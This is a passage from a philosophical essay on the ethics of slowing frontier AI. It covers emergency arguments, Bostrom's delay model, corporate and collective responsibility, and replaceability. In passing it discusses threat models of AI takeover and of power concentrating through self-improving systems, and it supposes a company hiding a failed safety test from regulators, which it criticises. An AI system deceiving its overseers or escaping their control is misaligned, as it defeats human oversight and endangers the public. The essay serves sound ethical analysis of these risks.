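Waiting can also have a terrible prognosis. Amodei fears that a halt would let authoritarian states build AI first, and a permanent dictatorship might well damage what Jonas called the essence of humanity. When both choices put everything at stake, Jonas's rule doesn't settle which to choose, and people have to go back to estimating probabilities. The rule still applies when a company weighs a permanent danger against profit or faster progress.

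### How much morality can ask

Singer's stronger principle can easily demand too much. Suppose an engineer has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction if she gives up all her free time for three years. About 8 billion people are alive, so she would save 8,000 lives in expectation. Hardly any private sacrifice compares with 8,000 deaths, so the principle apparently requires her to give up her free time, her savings and perhaps her marriage.

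Many ethicists think a moral theory that requires this much of people must be wrong, or at least needs revision. They call this the demandingness objection. *A Duty to treat?*, a paper about the duties of doctors in Bangladesh during COVID-19, notes that critics usually raise it against consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences, but that some also raise it against Kant's ethics of duty.

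Singer replied that people's reluctance to do something isn't evidence against a duty to do it, since most people are partly selfish and can be expected to fall short. He accepted a practical limit on sacrifice, because people who wear themselves out become less useful. He also separated what we ought to do ourselves from what we should demand of others, since people might ignore a public code that asks too much. On this view, a researcher may conclude that she ought to spend her evenings working for the cause, but her employer can't demand it on those grounds.

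This reply works better for famine than for AI. Relief organisations could show Singer's readers roughly what a donation would achieve, but nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance. If the engineer's work is as likely to bring a dangerous system closer as to make it safer, her expected contribution is zero. Nobody should have to lose her marriage because of an invented number, though the fault may lie in the number rather than the theory. Singer's weaker principle avoids most of this difficulty because it requires only acts that involve no significant sacrifice, and an employee of a frontier company can do many of these.

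Utilitarianism.net's *Study Guide* to Singer's essay lists repeatability among the objections to his argument. Someone who must save a child from a pond today may have to save another tomorrow, and every day after that. This objection has less force if the emergency is short.

### Emergency as a licence

In August 1914 the German chancellor told parliament that the invasion of neutral Belgium broke international law and that "necessity knows no law". Early in the Second World War, Winston Churchill spoke of a "supreme emergency" when he urged the British cabinet to act against shipments of iron ore to Germany through the waters of neutral Norway. The political philosopher Michael Walzer thinks neither government faced a real necessity. Each wanted a quicker or easier victory and planned to get it by harming a country that had done nothing to deserve it.

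Walzer nonetheless believes that supreme emergencies occur, and he argues hesitantly that Britain was in one when it began to bomb German cities. *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys* (Sandin, 2008) sets out Walzer's conditions. The danger must be imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind", such as a threat to a community's survival and deepest values. The forbidden act must be necessary to avert the danger and must not cause a worse disaster. Even then, the prohibition remains in force, and those who override it are still guilty of a wrong.

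Human extinction would clearly be horrifying enough. Imminence is harder to establish, because people can't be certain which period is the final one until it has ended. Necessity is harder still, because it requires showing that catastrophe would otherwise follow, that the violation would prevent it, and that nothing milder would prevent it.

Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends Walzer's exemption as a tightly limited one. But the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, considers whether our enemies could use it too. A government that sabotages a foreign data centre because superintelligence is near must expect the other government to reason the same way. A company might decide it is justified in hiding a failed test from regulators because a less careful competitor would otherwise get ahead, and the competitor might be thinking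 the same about it.

Sandin tests the argument on a case with no enemy. He imagines farmers who live so close to their pigs and ducks that a deadly influenza virus is about to emerge among them. The farmers have done nothing wrong and don't know about the danger, but the only way to stop a pandemic is to lock them up or force-feed them drugs with sometimes lethal side effects. He concludes that we should be extremely wary of emergency arguments, especially in cases like this.

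Sandin also examines five rules that the philosopher Brian Orend proposed for countries in a supreme emergency: use extreme measures only as a last resort, announce them publicly, appeal for international help, act only to survive, and have a reasonable chance of success. Orend meant them as advice on how to survive. Sandin objects that secrecy sometimes serves survival better, and that most of the rules make sense only as moral rules. As moral rules, they would be a useful test for AI. The publicity rule would exclude many measures, because outsiders cannot check a claim of necessity that rests on unreleased models and private data.

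Critics of emergency powers also fear that they outlast the emergency. *Emergency Politics After Globalization* traces the theory behind these powers to the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who in 1922 described the state of exception as a moment when an authority emerges that makes new law. Jonas considered whether a tyranny might cope better with an ecological crisis, and critics accused him of eco-authoritarianism. *Return to Status Quo Ante*, which concerns pandemics, argues that emergency measures must leave a way back to normal politics, because only normal politics can make decisions legitimate. Pandemics eventually subside, but knowledge of how to build superintelligence would remain, so emergency powers to prevent it would have no natural end. Any lasting limit on AI should therefore be an ordinary law that voters can have repealed.

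These objections do not count against postponing a training run or requiring safety tests, because neither needs special permission. A company that waits violates nobody's rights, and a legislature that requires tests treats AI companies much as it already treats drug companies.

### People whom AI already harms

TVW, Washington State's public affairs broadcaster, reports a common complaint that talk of an AI doomsday distracts from the technology's more immediate effects. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They trace the goal of building artificial general intelligence to a group of ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, that they say grew out of twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that pursuing this goal harms marginalised people and centralises power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting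 humanity" helps those responsible evade accountability.

In survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether worry about the future crowds out worry about the present. They found that reading about existential risk did not reduce people's concern about immediate harms. But a survey can't show how legislatures divide their limited time or how foundations divide their limited money. Some measures address both immediate and future harms. A law that makes companies liable for carelessly releasing AI systems would help people whom a system injures next month, and might also prevent a much worse harm later.

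Gebru and Torres also disagree less with advocates of slowing down than their tone suggests. They argue that engineers can't properly test a system with no defined purpose, and that researchers should build tools for specific tasks instead. Frontier companies that took this advice would give up the race altogether, which is far more than Anthropic did when it postponed a run by six weeks.

The objection is strongest where a company causes the present harm itself. A factory owner can't justify underpaying his workers by giving the money to cancer research. Likewise, a frontier company can't excuse mistreating the people who label its training data by pointing to its work on alignment. An emergency may be a reason to put more effort into addressing a future danger, but the company still has obligations to the people it has already wronged.

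### Who would hold the power

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the danger of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. TVW quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will mediate all the information people receive. If voters believe that only a few careful companies can be trusted with advanced AI, those companies could end up deciding what everyone else reads.

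Safety rules can have this effect even when nobody intends it. Suppose a rule requires a test that costs every company 10 million dollars. That is 0.2 per cent of the budget of a company that spends 5 billion, and half the budget of one that spends 20 million. The rule would hardly slow the leader but might put the smaller company out of business.

Regulators can gain too much power as well. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists ways a pause could backfire. A government might exempt its military, so development would continue with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup. Enforcing a pause might also require a strong system of control, which could push a country towards totalitarianism.

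The best reply to this objection is that leaving companies alone may concentrate power faster than regulating them would. If AI systems begin to build their successors, the first company to reach that point might pull so far ahead that no competitor, court or parliament could restrain it. Both sides then fear concentrated power but disagree about what would cause it. A legislature can still take the objection into account by applying the rules only to the largest training runs, giving the testing to bodies that neither the companies nor the security services control, and publishing the results.

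### Deaths during a delay

Singer's principle covers preventable deaths from any cause, and about 170,000 people die every day. If a superintelligence could cure diseases and ageing, some of the people who die during a delay in building it would otherwise have lived. *Superintelligence 27*, from a reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, notes that the book already said that concern for people now alive favours building it sooner.

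In his 2026 paper, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 if it goes well, because medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it at once raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

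The model compares launching now with never launching. To judge a delay, one has to weigh the deaths during it against the safety it brings. Assume the following:

- 8 billion people are alive, and 62 million of them die in a year (170,000 a day).
- A launch today has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that this is roughly the median view among AI researchers in one set of surveys.
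- A successful launch ends all deaths immediately.
- The delay lasts one year and affects nothing except these deaths and the risk at launch.
- Every death counts equally, and people not yet born do not count.

Launching now then has an expected toll of 800 million deaths. If everyone waits, 62 million people die during the year, and the other 7.94 billion face whatever risk remains. The two expected tolls are equal when that risk is 9.3 per cent. If a year of safety work cuts the risk by a tenth, to 9 per cent, waiting saves about 24 million lives in expectation. If the work achieves nothing, waiting adds about 56 million expected deaths.

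Bostrom gives a formula for the best length of delay, measured by expected years of life:

T = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r) / (m − n)]

Here p is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, m is the yearly death rate before launch and n is the rate after a successful one. If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. Bostrom sets m at 2.5 per cent and n at 0.07 per cent. For a risk of 10 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, r is 0.105 and the quantity in brackets is 0.54, so there should be no delay. The simpler calculation showed the opposite.

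The difference comes from the assumed death rate. A constant rate of 2.5 per cent gives a life expectancy of 40 years, as Bostrom intends, but it also implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Actual death rates are low for most people and climb steeply in old age. With the actual overall rate of about 0.78 per cent, the same formula gives a delay of about four and a half years. The rate would rise somewhat as the present population aged, but for short delays Bostrom's assumption greatly overstates how many people die waiting.

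His more elaborate models allow for people who value the near future more, expect a better life after superintelligence, or dislike risking the years they have. Under these assumptions, a pause of months or a few years is often best, preferably a late one. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest in the first weeks or months after a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. He therefore suggests moving quickly until that point and being ready to slow down afterwards, though he says the analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

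The answer changes if future people count. In an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that a utilitarian who cares about all possible lives should put safety before speed. If a good future would last a billion years, a year's delay loses about a billionth of it, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth the delay. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse this perspective too, but left it for future work that might never get done.

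In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström considers that omission irresponsible. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and he objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, which a surgeon asks for before operating. He thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but that consent from a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum.

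A defender of speed can answer that people who die during a delay never consented to it. That is true, but the survivors of a delay can still decide to launch, while a failed launch leaves nobody to decide anything. Jonas would add that individual deaths don't justify risking humanity, because each of us is going to die but old age does not threaten humanity as a whole. He thought it could be right to risk everything to escape the greatest evil, but never merely to improve things.

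People also differ in how long they can wait. Bostrom notes that old or ill people have reason to want an earlier launch than young, healthy people. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger ones. A company's directors may therefore choose, in good faith, a risk that suits people of their own age but is much too high for their grandchildren.

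### Which duties need the emergency

Even without an emergency, employees and companies ought to report safety tests honestly, tell people about serious risks they are being exposed to, protect models from theft, remedy the harms they already cause, and keep a working way to stop a training run. These duties rarely require great sacrifices or take away anyone's rights. They also give outsiders more power over companies, and they hardly delay any cures.

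A duty to postpone a training run by a few months needs more support. Someone who defends it has to show that the danger is grave and that the delay would make the system safer by enough to justify delaying treatments. She doesn't have to show that the decisive years have begun, as the full crunch-time claim holds. By the calculation above, a year's delay without useful safety work is worse than no delay, so the duty to wait comes with a duty to use the time well.

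A halt lasting decades is different, because today's sick and elderly would not live to see the end of it. It could be right if the danger were very great and shrinking slowly, or if future people counted heavily. A researcher could have a duty to devote her career to the cause or sacrifice her family life for it only if the period were decisive and her own contribution were likely to matter. Both duties depend on claims that some reasonable people reject.

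Even the full emergency claim does not by itself justify a government seizing data centres without a court order or a company deceiving its regulator. Each would also have to meet Walzer's conditions, and a company that deceives its regulator has kept the evidence from the people best placed to check whether it meets them.

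## Who can hold a shared duty, and how it is divided

A duty to test models honestly or to postpone a training run needs someone to carry it out. When one engineer runs a test, reporting the result is plainly her job. But a training run involves many employees, a company with competitors, and a government that could have forbidden it. Working out who owes what requires deciding which groups can have duties, then dividing the duties among those able to carry them out.

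### How a company can be an agent

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the philosopher Peter French argued that companies can be morally responsible because each has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who answers to whom and rules for which decisions count as the company's own. If a board votes under those rules to start a training run, the company has decided to start it. One director may have voted yes to please the chief executive and another because she owns shares, but the company's reasons are the ones in its policies and plans.

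List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* counts something as an intentional agent if it has representations of how things are, goals for how they should be, and a capacity to act on both. Economists explain what firms do by attributing beliefs and goals to them, and some international relations theorists do the same with states. List argues that if we can't explain a group's behaviour any other way, we have a provisional reason to think the group really has beliefs and goals, just as we believe in gravity because physics relies on it. Pedestrians on a street fail this test because attributing a common purpose to them explains nothing. Workers on strike act jointly, but they fail it too because each worker still decides for herself.

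A group's judgement can even differ from that of every member. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) describes an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which three employees vote on whether to give up some pay for a workplace safety measure. Most think the danger is serious, most think the measure would be effective, and most think the loss of pay is bearable. Majority votes on these three claims would therefore support the measure, but each employee rejects one of the claims and so opposes it.

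The same thing can happen on the board of an AI company. Suppose the company's policy is to start a training run if, and only if, three conditions hold, and the directors judge them as follows:

| | Is security good enough? | Would the tests reveal a dangerous model? | Could staff stop the run in time? | Start the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
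| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on each condition and then applies the policy, the company starts a run that all three directors oppose. If the board votes only on the run, the company violates its own policy by not starting, because a majority finds each condition satisfied. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure always gives complete and consistent results if it accepts every consistent set of individual views, counts all members equally, and decides each proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition. A group that wants to be consistent must therefore sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject.

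Real directors would probably notice the result and object. But in a large company, different teams may judge security, testing and the means of stopping a run without anyone asking them about the run as a whole. A rule requiring every director to accept every condition would have prevented this run, so the people who write the company's procedures share responsibility for the risks it takes.

A cat is an intentional agent, with beliefs and goals, but it has no moral duties. List and Pettit say in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can form judgements about what is right, and has enough control to act on them. A frontier AI company can meet all three conditions, since its board can put a safety question on the agenda, hear evidence and cancel a training run.

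Some philosophers remain unconvinced that groups can be responsible. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's evolutionary research on how individuals coordinate their intentions, and asks whether groups really exist. Others accept that companies could be responsible but think we could achieve just as much without saying so.

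In *The future of AI in our hands?*, Persson and Hedlund (2021) doubt that companies can be responsible in any deep sense, since companies are not conscious and can't form preferences of their own. They still assign responsibilities to companies, because the law and ordinary speech already do so and it is useful. This practical approach is enough for most forward-looking duties. Someone who thinks that only individuals have duties can read "the company ought to delay the run" as a demand on the people who have the authority under company procedures to delay it.

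A company's responsibility doesn't excuse its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a separate controversy about whether and how to distribute a group's responsibility among its members. A director who argued against a harmful run deserves very different treatment from a director at the same company who concealed a failed test.

### Why an industry is not an agent

A company can pass List's test, but the AI industry fails it because each frontier company has its own board and plans, and we explain what the industry does by how those plans interact. A trade association that can only publish statements changes little. But if the companies gave a joint body the power to stop any member's training run, that body could be a group agent with a duty of its own.

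Humanity is even further from being an agent. The United Nations has procedures for making decisions, but any of five states can veto a Security Council resolution. No procedure lets eight billion people decide together whether to build superintelligence.

Suppose five companies could remove a grave danger by pausing together, but none could remove it by pausing alone. If only agents have duties, and no agent can remove the danger, then nobody has a duty to remove it. Many philosophers find this conclusion hard to accept and have proposed several ways to avoid it.

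### Duties without an organisation

Virginia Held's essay *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970) began much of this debate. She imagines strangers in a subway carriage who watch one passenger attack another, although together they could easily restrain the attacker. Held thinks we may blame them collectively if any reasonable person would have seen what to do. In another case, passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building and disagree about how to free him. Because the right method isn't obvious, she blames them only for failing to organise themselves into a group that could choose one.

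The AI companies' situation is closer to the collapsed building. They disagree about whether to pause, for how long, and how to check that everyone has paused. On Held's view, their disagreement doesn't excuse them if they never set up a way to resolve it. This charge is much more plausible against five companies than against eight billion people, because the leaders of five companies can telephone one another.

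The philosopher Schmid thinks that strangers can be collectively responsible without being organised, if they have the right sort of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together. The passengers in the subway plausibly have it. People who expect superintelligence within two years and people who regard AI as a normal technology do not share such knowledge about a general pause, but they may share it about smaller matters, such as warning one another when somebody steals a model.

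In *Group Duties* (2019), Stephanie Collins denies that a collection without a decision procedure can have duties. Instead, each member can have a duty to take steps towards forming a body able to act, and that body can then have the duty to act. For example, the head of a frontier company might owe her competitors a serious proposal for a joint body and an honest answer to theirs. This view has the advantage of specifying what each person should do. If the company head makes a fair offer and her competitors refuse it, only she has done her part so far.

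One objection is that people can often act together without first forming a group agent. If a beam has fallen on a child and it takes three adults to lift it, they should simply lift it. Anne Schwenkenbecher argues that individuals can hold such a duty jointly. The three adults share one duty, which is neither a group agent's duty nor just a set of three separate duties. Each adult asks what "we" could do, sees that lifting the beam is best, and takes hold of it. Collins's critics can add that a joint duty explains why anyone should organise at all.

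Bill Wringe argues that everyone on Earth has joint duties. The usual objection is that humanity isn't an agent and so can't have obligations. Wringe replies that a group that isn't an agent can have an obligation if it is addressed to individuals who can act on it. Schwenkenbecher denies that all human beings together have a duty to mitigate climate change or end global poverty, because they are not jointly able to do so in the way that a few people at an accident are jointly able to help.

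Her limit seems right for AI for now. Telling a nurse in Lagos that humanity ought to slow AI development gives her nothing to do until someone works out what her part would be. Wringe can answer that the shared obligation is why someone should work it out. Even so, the practical work would fall on those who can design and set up institutions, as Collins would also recommend.

In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political theorist Iris Marion Young describes a single mother at risk of homelessness, although no landlord, employer or official has treated her especially badly. Many people following ordinary rules have together produced the housing market that puts her at risk. Young holds that everyone who contributes to such a social structure by taking part in it shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. This responsibility concerns future action and doesn't imply guilt.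 How much each person should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change, and ability to act through groups they already belong to.

Young's account can cover people whom the other theories might miss, such as investors, chip makers, and customers who pay for the newest model. It also distinguishes those with more influence, such as a pension fund with a large holding in an AI company, from those with little, such as one of the fund's pensioners. Its weakness is that almost everyone takes part in an economy that uses AI, so participation alone is a poor guide to who should act first. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the book's foreword, also objected to separating responsibility from guilt, because people could then neglect their responsibilities forever without being at fault.

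These theories agree more about what to do than about why. If the head of a frontier company thinks a verified joint pause is necessary and could propose one without much sacrifice, each theory gives her a reason to do so. They disagree about what follows if she tries and fails. Collins can say the executive has met her own duty. Held could still blame the collection of companies, and Young would expect the executive to keep looking for other people to work with.

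### The problem of many hands

Even an organised project can produce a harm for which nobody seems responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about this problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the responsibility of public officials. *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation* (Hedlund, 2022) gives the example of contractors who each supply part of a larger project. Each can answer for her own part, but the outcome depends on how the parts combine, and none can reasonably answer for the whole.

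Suppose ten teams work on a training run, and each accepts a 1 per cent chance that it has missed a serious fault. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one team has missed a serious fault is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. With thirty teams, it is about 26 per cent. Each team may have been reasonably careful, but the company has taken a risk that none of them would have accepted. To prevent this, the company has to make someone responsible for the total risk before the run begins and give them the authority to stop the run.

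The problem is harder between companies, because nobody has authority over all of them. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, analyse a similar case in which factories dump waste into a river and 15 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. In their analysis, a factory is responsible only if it could have guaranteed that the fish survived whatever the others did. If two factories each dump 10 kilograms, both are responsible, because either could have saved the fish by holding back. If each dumps 20 kilograms at the same time, neither is responsible, because the other's waste would have killed the fish anyway. Jiang and Naumov call the absence of a responsible party a responsibility gap.

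The gap shrinks if the factories act in turn and know what has already happened. If the first factory holds back and the second dumps, the second is responsible, since it could have saved the fish. If the first factory dumps, neither could have guaranteed the fish's survival, but the first could have ensured, by holding back, that somebody would be responsible if the fish died. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. They prove that if any number of agents each act once in a fixed order, at least one is always responsible at some level.

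The factory example also applies to two companies, each about to train a model that would cause a disaster. If they start secretly at the same time, neither is responsible under this definition. Most people would reject that conclusion, which is a reason to doubt that responsibility requires being able to guarantee prevention. A company that knowingly starts a disastrous run seems at fault even if its competitor would have done the same, though its restraint might not achieve anything. The point about information does not depend on the strict definition. A company that knows its competitor has waited can't claim that it had to assume the competitor would go ahead. This is a reason to announce large training runs before they begin, or at least to notify a regulator that can inform other companies.

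Jiang and Naumov contrast their approach with one that assigns responsibility to the smallest group that could have prevented the harm. They warn that the latter can produce a "circle of blame", in which the group's members blame one another. The same can happen with duties that nobody has divided in advance.

### Five principles for dividing responsibility

The debate about climate change has produced several principles for dividing a shared burden. Persson and Hedlund apply five of them to guiding AI in a beneficial, safe and democratic direction. They don't try to show which is correct, and a fair division could combine several.

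Under a division based on effectiveness, each task goes to whoever can do it best. This gives most of the responsibility to large companies, international organisations and powerful governments. It leaves open whether ordinary individuals should have any, and environmental ethicists disagree about this. Fairness still matters for practical reasons, because people may refuse to cooperate with a division they consider grossly unfair.

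Equality can mean giving everyone the same responsibility, or dividing responsibility so that the benefits and risks of AI are more equal. People now differ too much in money, knowledge and power for everyone to have the same responsibility. But Persson and Hedlund expect that including more groups in decisions would bring in more perspectives and so spread the benefits and risks more evenly.

The argument relies on a link between responsibility and influence. An organisation that makes its board responsible for the accounts but forbids it to make any financial decisions acts irrationally and immorally. Likewise, anyone who makes a group responsible for AI must also give it the influence it needs to meet that responsibility.

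This link is also troubling because, if companies have the most responsibility, it seems to entitle them to the most influence, which they already have. Granting only the influence that a particular duty requires can reduce the problem. A company responsible for keeping its models secure needs authority over its staff and computers, but not authority to decide how much danger everyone else must accept.

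Desert normally concerns what people have already done. In climate ethics, for example, a country that has emitted a great deal may owe more than one that has emitted little. Most of the harm people fear from superintelligence hasn't happened, so Persson and Hedlund redefine desert as creating risks of future harm or potential for future benefits. People and companies that create such risks or potential have more responsibility for how AI develops. A frontier company can therefore have extra duties before its models have hurt anyone.

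This definition is hard to apply because people disagree about how much risk each company creates. It also counts both effects of a training run that creates a danger and the prospect of new medicines as increasing the company's responsibility, although only the danger explains why the company should pay for safety tests. Hedlund discusses a separate benefit principle, under which those who gain from an activity should help pay for its bad effects. This would include shareholders who never trained a model, though she notes that future benefits are hard to estimate.

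Persson and Hedlund define need here as vulnerability to the effects of AI. It can be a reason to give people either less responsibility or more. In climate ethics, people often say that poor countries should pay less because they already have enough to bear. Persson and Hedlund worry that exempting vulnerable people from responsibility for AI would also deprive them of influence, or give others an excuse to exclude them, so they see a case for giving vulnerable people more responsibility.

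The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from their own principle that responsibility requires influence. That principle doesn't imply that people must bear responsibility to have influence. A translator who may lose her income to AI can have a right to speak at a public hearing without having a duty to attend. If officials would ignore her unless she had a formal role, she should be able to choose one and be paid for her time.

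Ability covers knowledge, money, control and political influence. It limits all the other principles, since nobody has a duty to do what she can't do. But people can gain abilities. Persson and Hedlund conclude that if justice requires vulnerable people to take part in decisions, others have a duty to help them learn what they need to know. They also suggest that "can" may partly imply "ought" when everyone agrees that a task needs doing and the only question is who should do it. There is no such agreement on a general slowdown of AI, though it is easier to find on preventing theft of a dangerous model.

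### What technical experts owe

Researchers who build AI systems create some of the risk and understand it better than most people. The principles of desert and ability therefore both give them more responsibility than someone in an unrelated job. Persson and Hedlund leave open whether these researchers also have greater responsibilities in private life, as consumers and citizens.

A researcher fails in her responsibility if she is reckless or negligent. She is reckless if she knows her work exposes others to unjustified danger and continues anyway, and negligent if she doesn't know about the danger but should have looked for it. "I only wrote the code" is a poor excuse if she could have foreseen the misuse with an hour's thought. It is a better excuse if the danger depended on how ten teams' work combined, in which case the profession or the company should have looked for it.

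The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that scientists should consider the consequences of error before they make an empirical claim. Suppose a researcher must report whether a model is safe to develop further. Wrongly calling it dangerous would delay the company by six weeks, while wrongly calling it safe would do a thousand times as much harm. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, calling it safe has the lower expected harm only when 1,000p is less than 1 − p. This requires p to be below about 0.1 per cent, so being 95 per cent confident that the model is safe would be far from sufficient.

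This calculation relies on a value judgement that one error is a thousand times worse than the other. The researcher has no special authority to make that judgement for everyone. She can avoid making it by reporting her estimate of p and how unsure she is. If the board insists on a yes or no, she should say what threshold she used.

Hedlund found that when the European Union prepared its rules on AI, it made designers and other technical experts responsible for building ethics into AI systems but did not settle which values they should build in or who should choose those values. This gives the experts political influence whether they want it or not. Because of their expertise, they have a duty to explain how the technology works and what might go wrong, but that expertise is no reason for legislators to let them choose the values.

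### One training run under the five principles

Suppose a frontier company's latest model has failed a safety test, and the company plans to start training its next model in a month. The researcher who ran the test thinks the failure may be serious but isn't sure. A citizen of the same country uses AI occasionally and has no other connection with the company. The table shows what they would be asked to do, or offered, under each principle.

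| Principle | Frontier researcher | Frontier company | Ordinary citizen | Where it conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Report the failure, since few others know about it | Decide whether to delay, since it can stop the run | Very little, except through votes and campaigns | With equality, because insiders get nearly all the say |
| Equality | Have no more say than others over acceptable risk | Share decisions about acceptable risk with outsiders | Have an equal say through elected representatives | With effectiveness and ability, because outsiders know less and decide more slowly |
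| Desert | Answer for risks that her own work creates | Pay for testing and security, since it creates most of the risk | Almost nothing, since she creates almost no risk | With equality, if more responsibility brings more control |
| Need | Have protection if speaking out could cost her job | Claim no exemption, since others are more vulnerable | Have a say that reflects what she could lose | With itself, because vulnerability can justify more duties or fewer |
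| Ability | Explain the test, but not stop the run alone | Delay the run and tell regulators about the failure | Vote and speak, and do more if others help her learn | With need, because those most at risk often have the least time and money |

The table lists candidate duties for each of the three. They are candidates because someone could accept the principles and still reject a particular duty, for example because she thinks the danger is small.

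A frontier researcher would have duties to:

- Report the failed test accurately to the people who will decide about the run, including how unsure she is. No principle opposes this.
- Spend reasonable effort looking for harms outside her assigned task. Desert and ability support this, though ability also limits it if her manager gives her no time or information.
- Object inside the company if she thinks the conditions for the run aren't met, and go to a regulator if the company hides a serious danger. Effectiveness supports this strongly, but need can conflict with it if she would lose her income or her right to live in the country. Protection for whistleblowers would reduce the conflict.
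- Explain the technology to legislators and the public without presenting her own values as technical findings. Ability supports giving her a prominent role, while equality requires that she not dominate the decision.

A frontier company would have duties to:

- Write down conditions for starting a run, and adopt a voting rule that can't approve one against the judgement of every director. No principle opposes this.
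- Make a named person or committee responsible for the total risk of the run, with the authority to stop it. Effectiveness and ability support this.
- Pay for the testing and security that the run makes necessary. Desert supports this most clearly. Effectiveness could conflict with it if a public laboratory would run better tests, but the company could still pay for them.
- Tell a regulator about the failed test and the planned run before it begins. Equality and ability favour this. Effectiveness favours it too, unless the details would help competitors build a dangerous system, in which case the company should give them in confidence.
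- Let an outside body with democratic authority set the limit of acceptable risk. Equality and need support this, but effectiveness may conflict with it if the body lacks expertise or takes years to decide.
- Take part in good faith in setting up a body that could coordinate a pause among companies, within competition law. Held and Collins both give reasons for this duty, and effectiveness supports it because one company can't coordinate the others alone.

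An ordinary citizen would have duties to:

- Learn enough about AI policy to make a sensible choice when it is an issue in an election. Equality supports this, while need limits it for people with little time or education.
- Vote for, or ask her representative for, the rules she honestly thinks best. These could be stricter rules or looser ones, since the duty is to take part and not to reach a particular conclusion.
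- Join with others through a union, professional body or campaign if she has the time and thinks the matter important. Need conflicts with itself here. The people whom AI threatens most have the strongest reason to organise, but asking most of them would add to the burdens of those who can least afford it.

The citizen has no duty to stop the run, because she cannot stop it. Her government may be able to, and it owes her a way to influence what it does. A citizen of a country without a frontier company can ask her government to seek a treaty or a place on an international body. If no such body will hear her government, Persson and Hedlund's principle implies that nobody can fairly assign her responsibility for the run while denying her any say in it.

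## Whether restraint matters if others carry on

An engineer considering turning down dangerous work and a company considering postponing a training run can both object that their sacrifice seems to achieve nothing if someone else will carry on anyway. The two cases differ because an employer can usually find another engineer, while only a handful of companies could take over a frontier company's work.

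### Replaceability

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a given person or company did not. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, explains it with the example of Sophie, a graduate who could work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country. She would save ten lives a week, but if she turned the job down, the charity might hire someone who would save nine. In that case, her taking the job would save one extra life a week.

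The same subtraction applies to harm. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company and gives much of her salary to charity. If she had refused the job, someone else would have taken it and caused the same emissions, so her accepting it leaves nobody worse off, and her donations make other people better off. MacAskill compares her to Jim, a character in a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Jim can save 19 people by killing one person who would have died anyway. Williams used the case to criticise utilitarianism, but even he thought Jim should probably kill that person.

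Williams's other example was George, who is offered a job at a chemical weapons factory and knows that a more zealous person will take it if he refuses. Williams thought George's opposition to such weapons gave him a strong reason to refuse. MacAskill grants this, but thinks many people have no such commitment or are mistaken in holding one. He points to Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm he hated in order to pay for Karl Marx's research, and to Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews.

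Schindler's example is less useful to an AI engineer than it looks, because he deliberately ran his factories badly. An engineer who joined a frontier company intending to work badly would be deceiving her employer, and one who works well can't use Schindler's defence. MacAskill also refuses to extend his argument to contract killers, even though they are easy to replace, so being replaceable can't be enough to make a job acceptable.

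Workers are less often fully replaceable than people think. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours helped to popularise the idea that if you turn down a job, someone else will do it just as well, but later partly withdrew it. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) warns that nobody should be confident of having little impact without a much more detailed analysis. Suppose a frontier company wants 100 engineers and can find only 90 who are good enough. If one declines, the company has 89. Even where a replacement is available, the company presumably made its first offer to the person it expected to do the job best, and if the work is harmful, that person would probably do more harm than the replacement.

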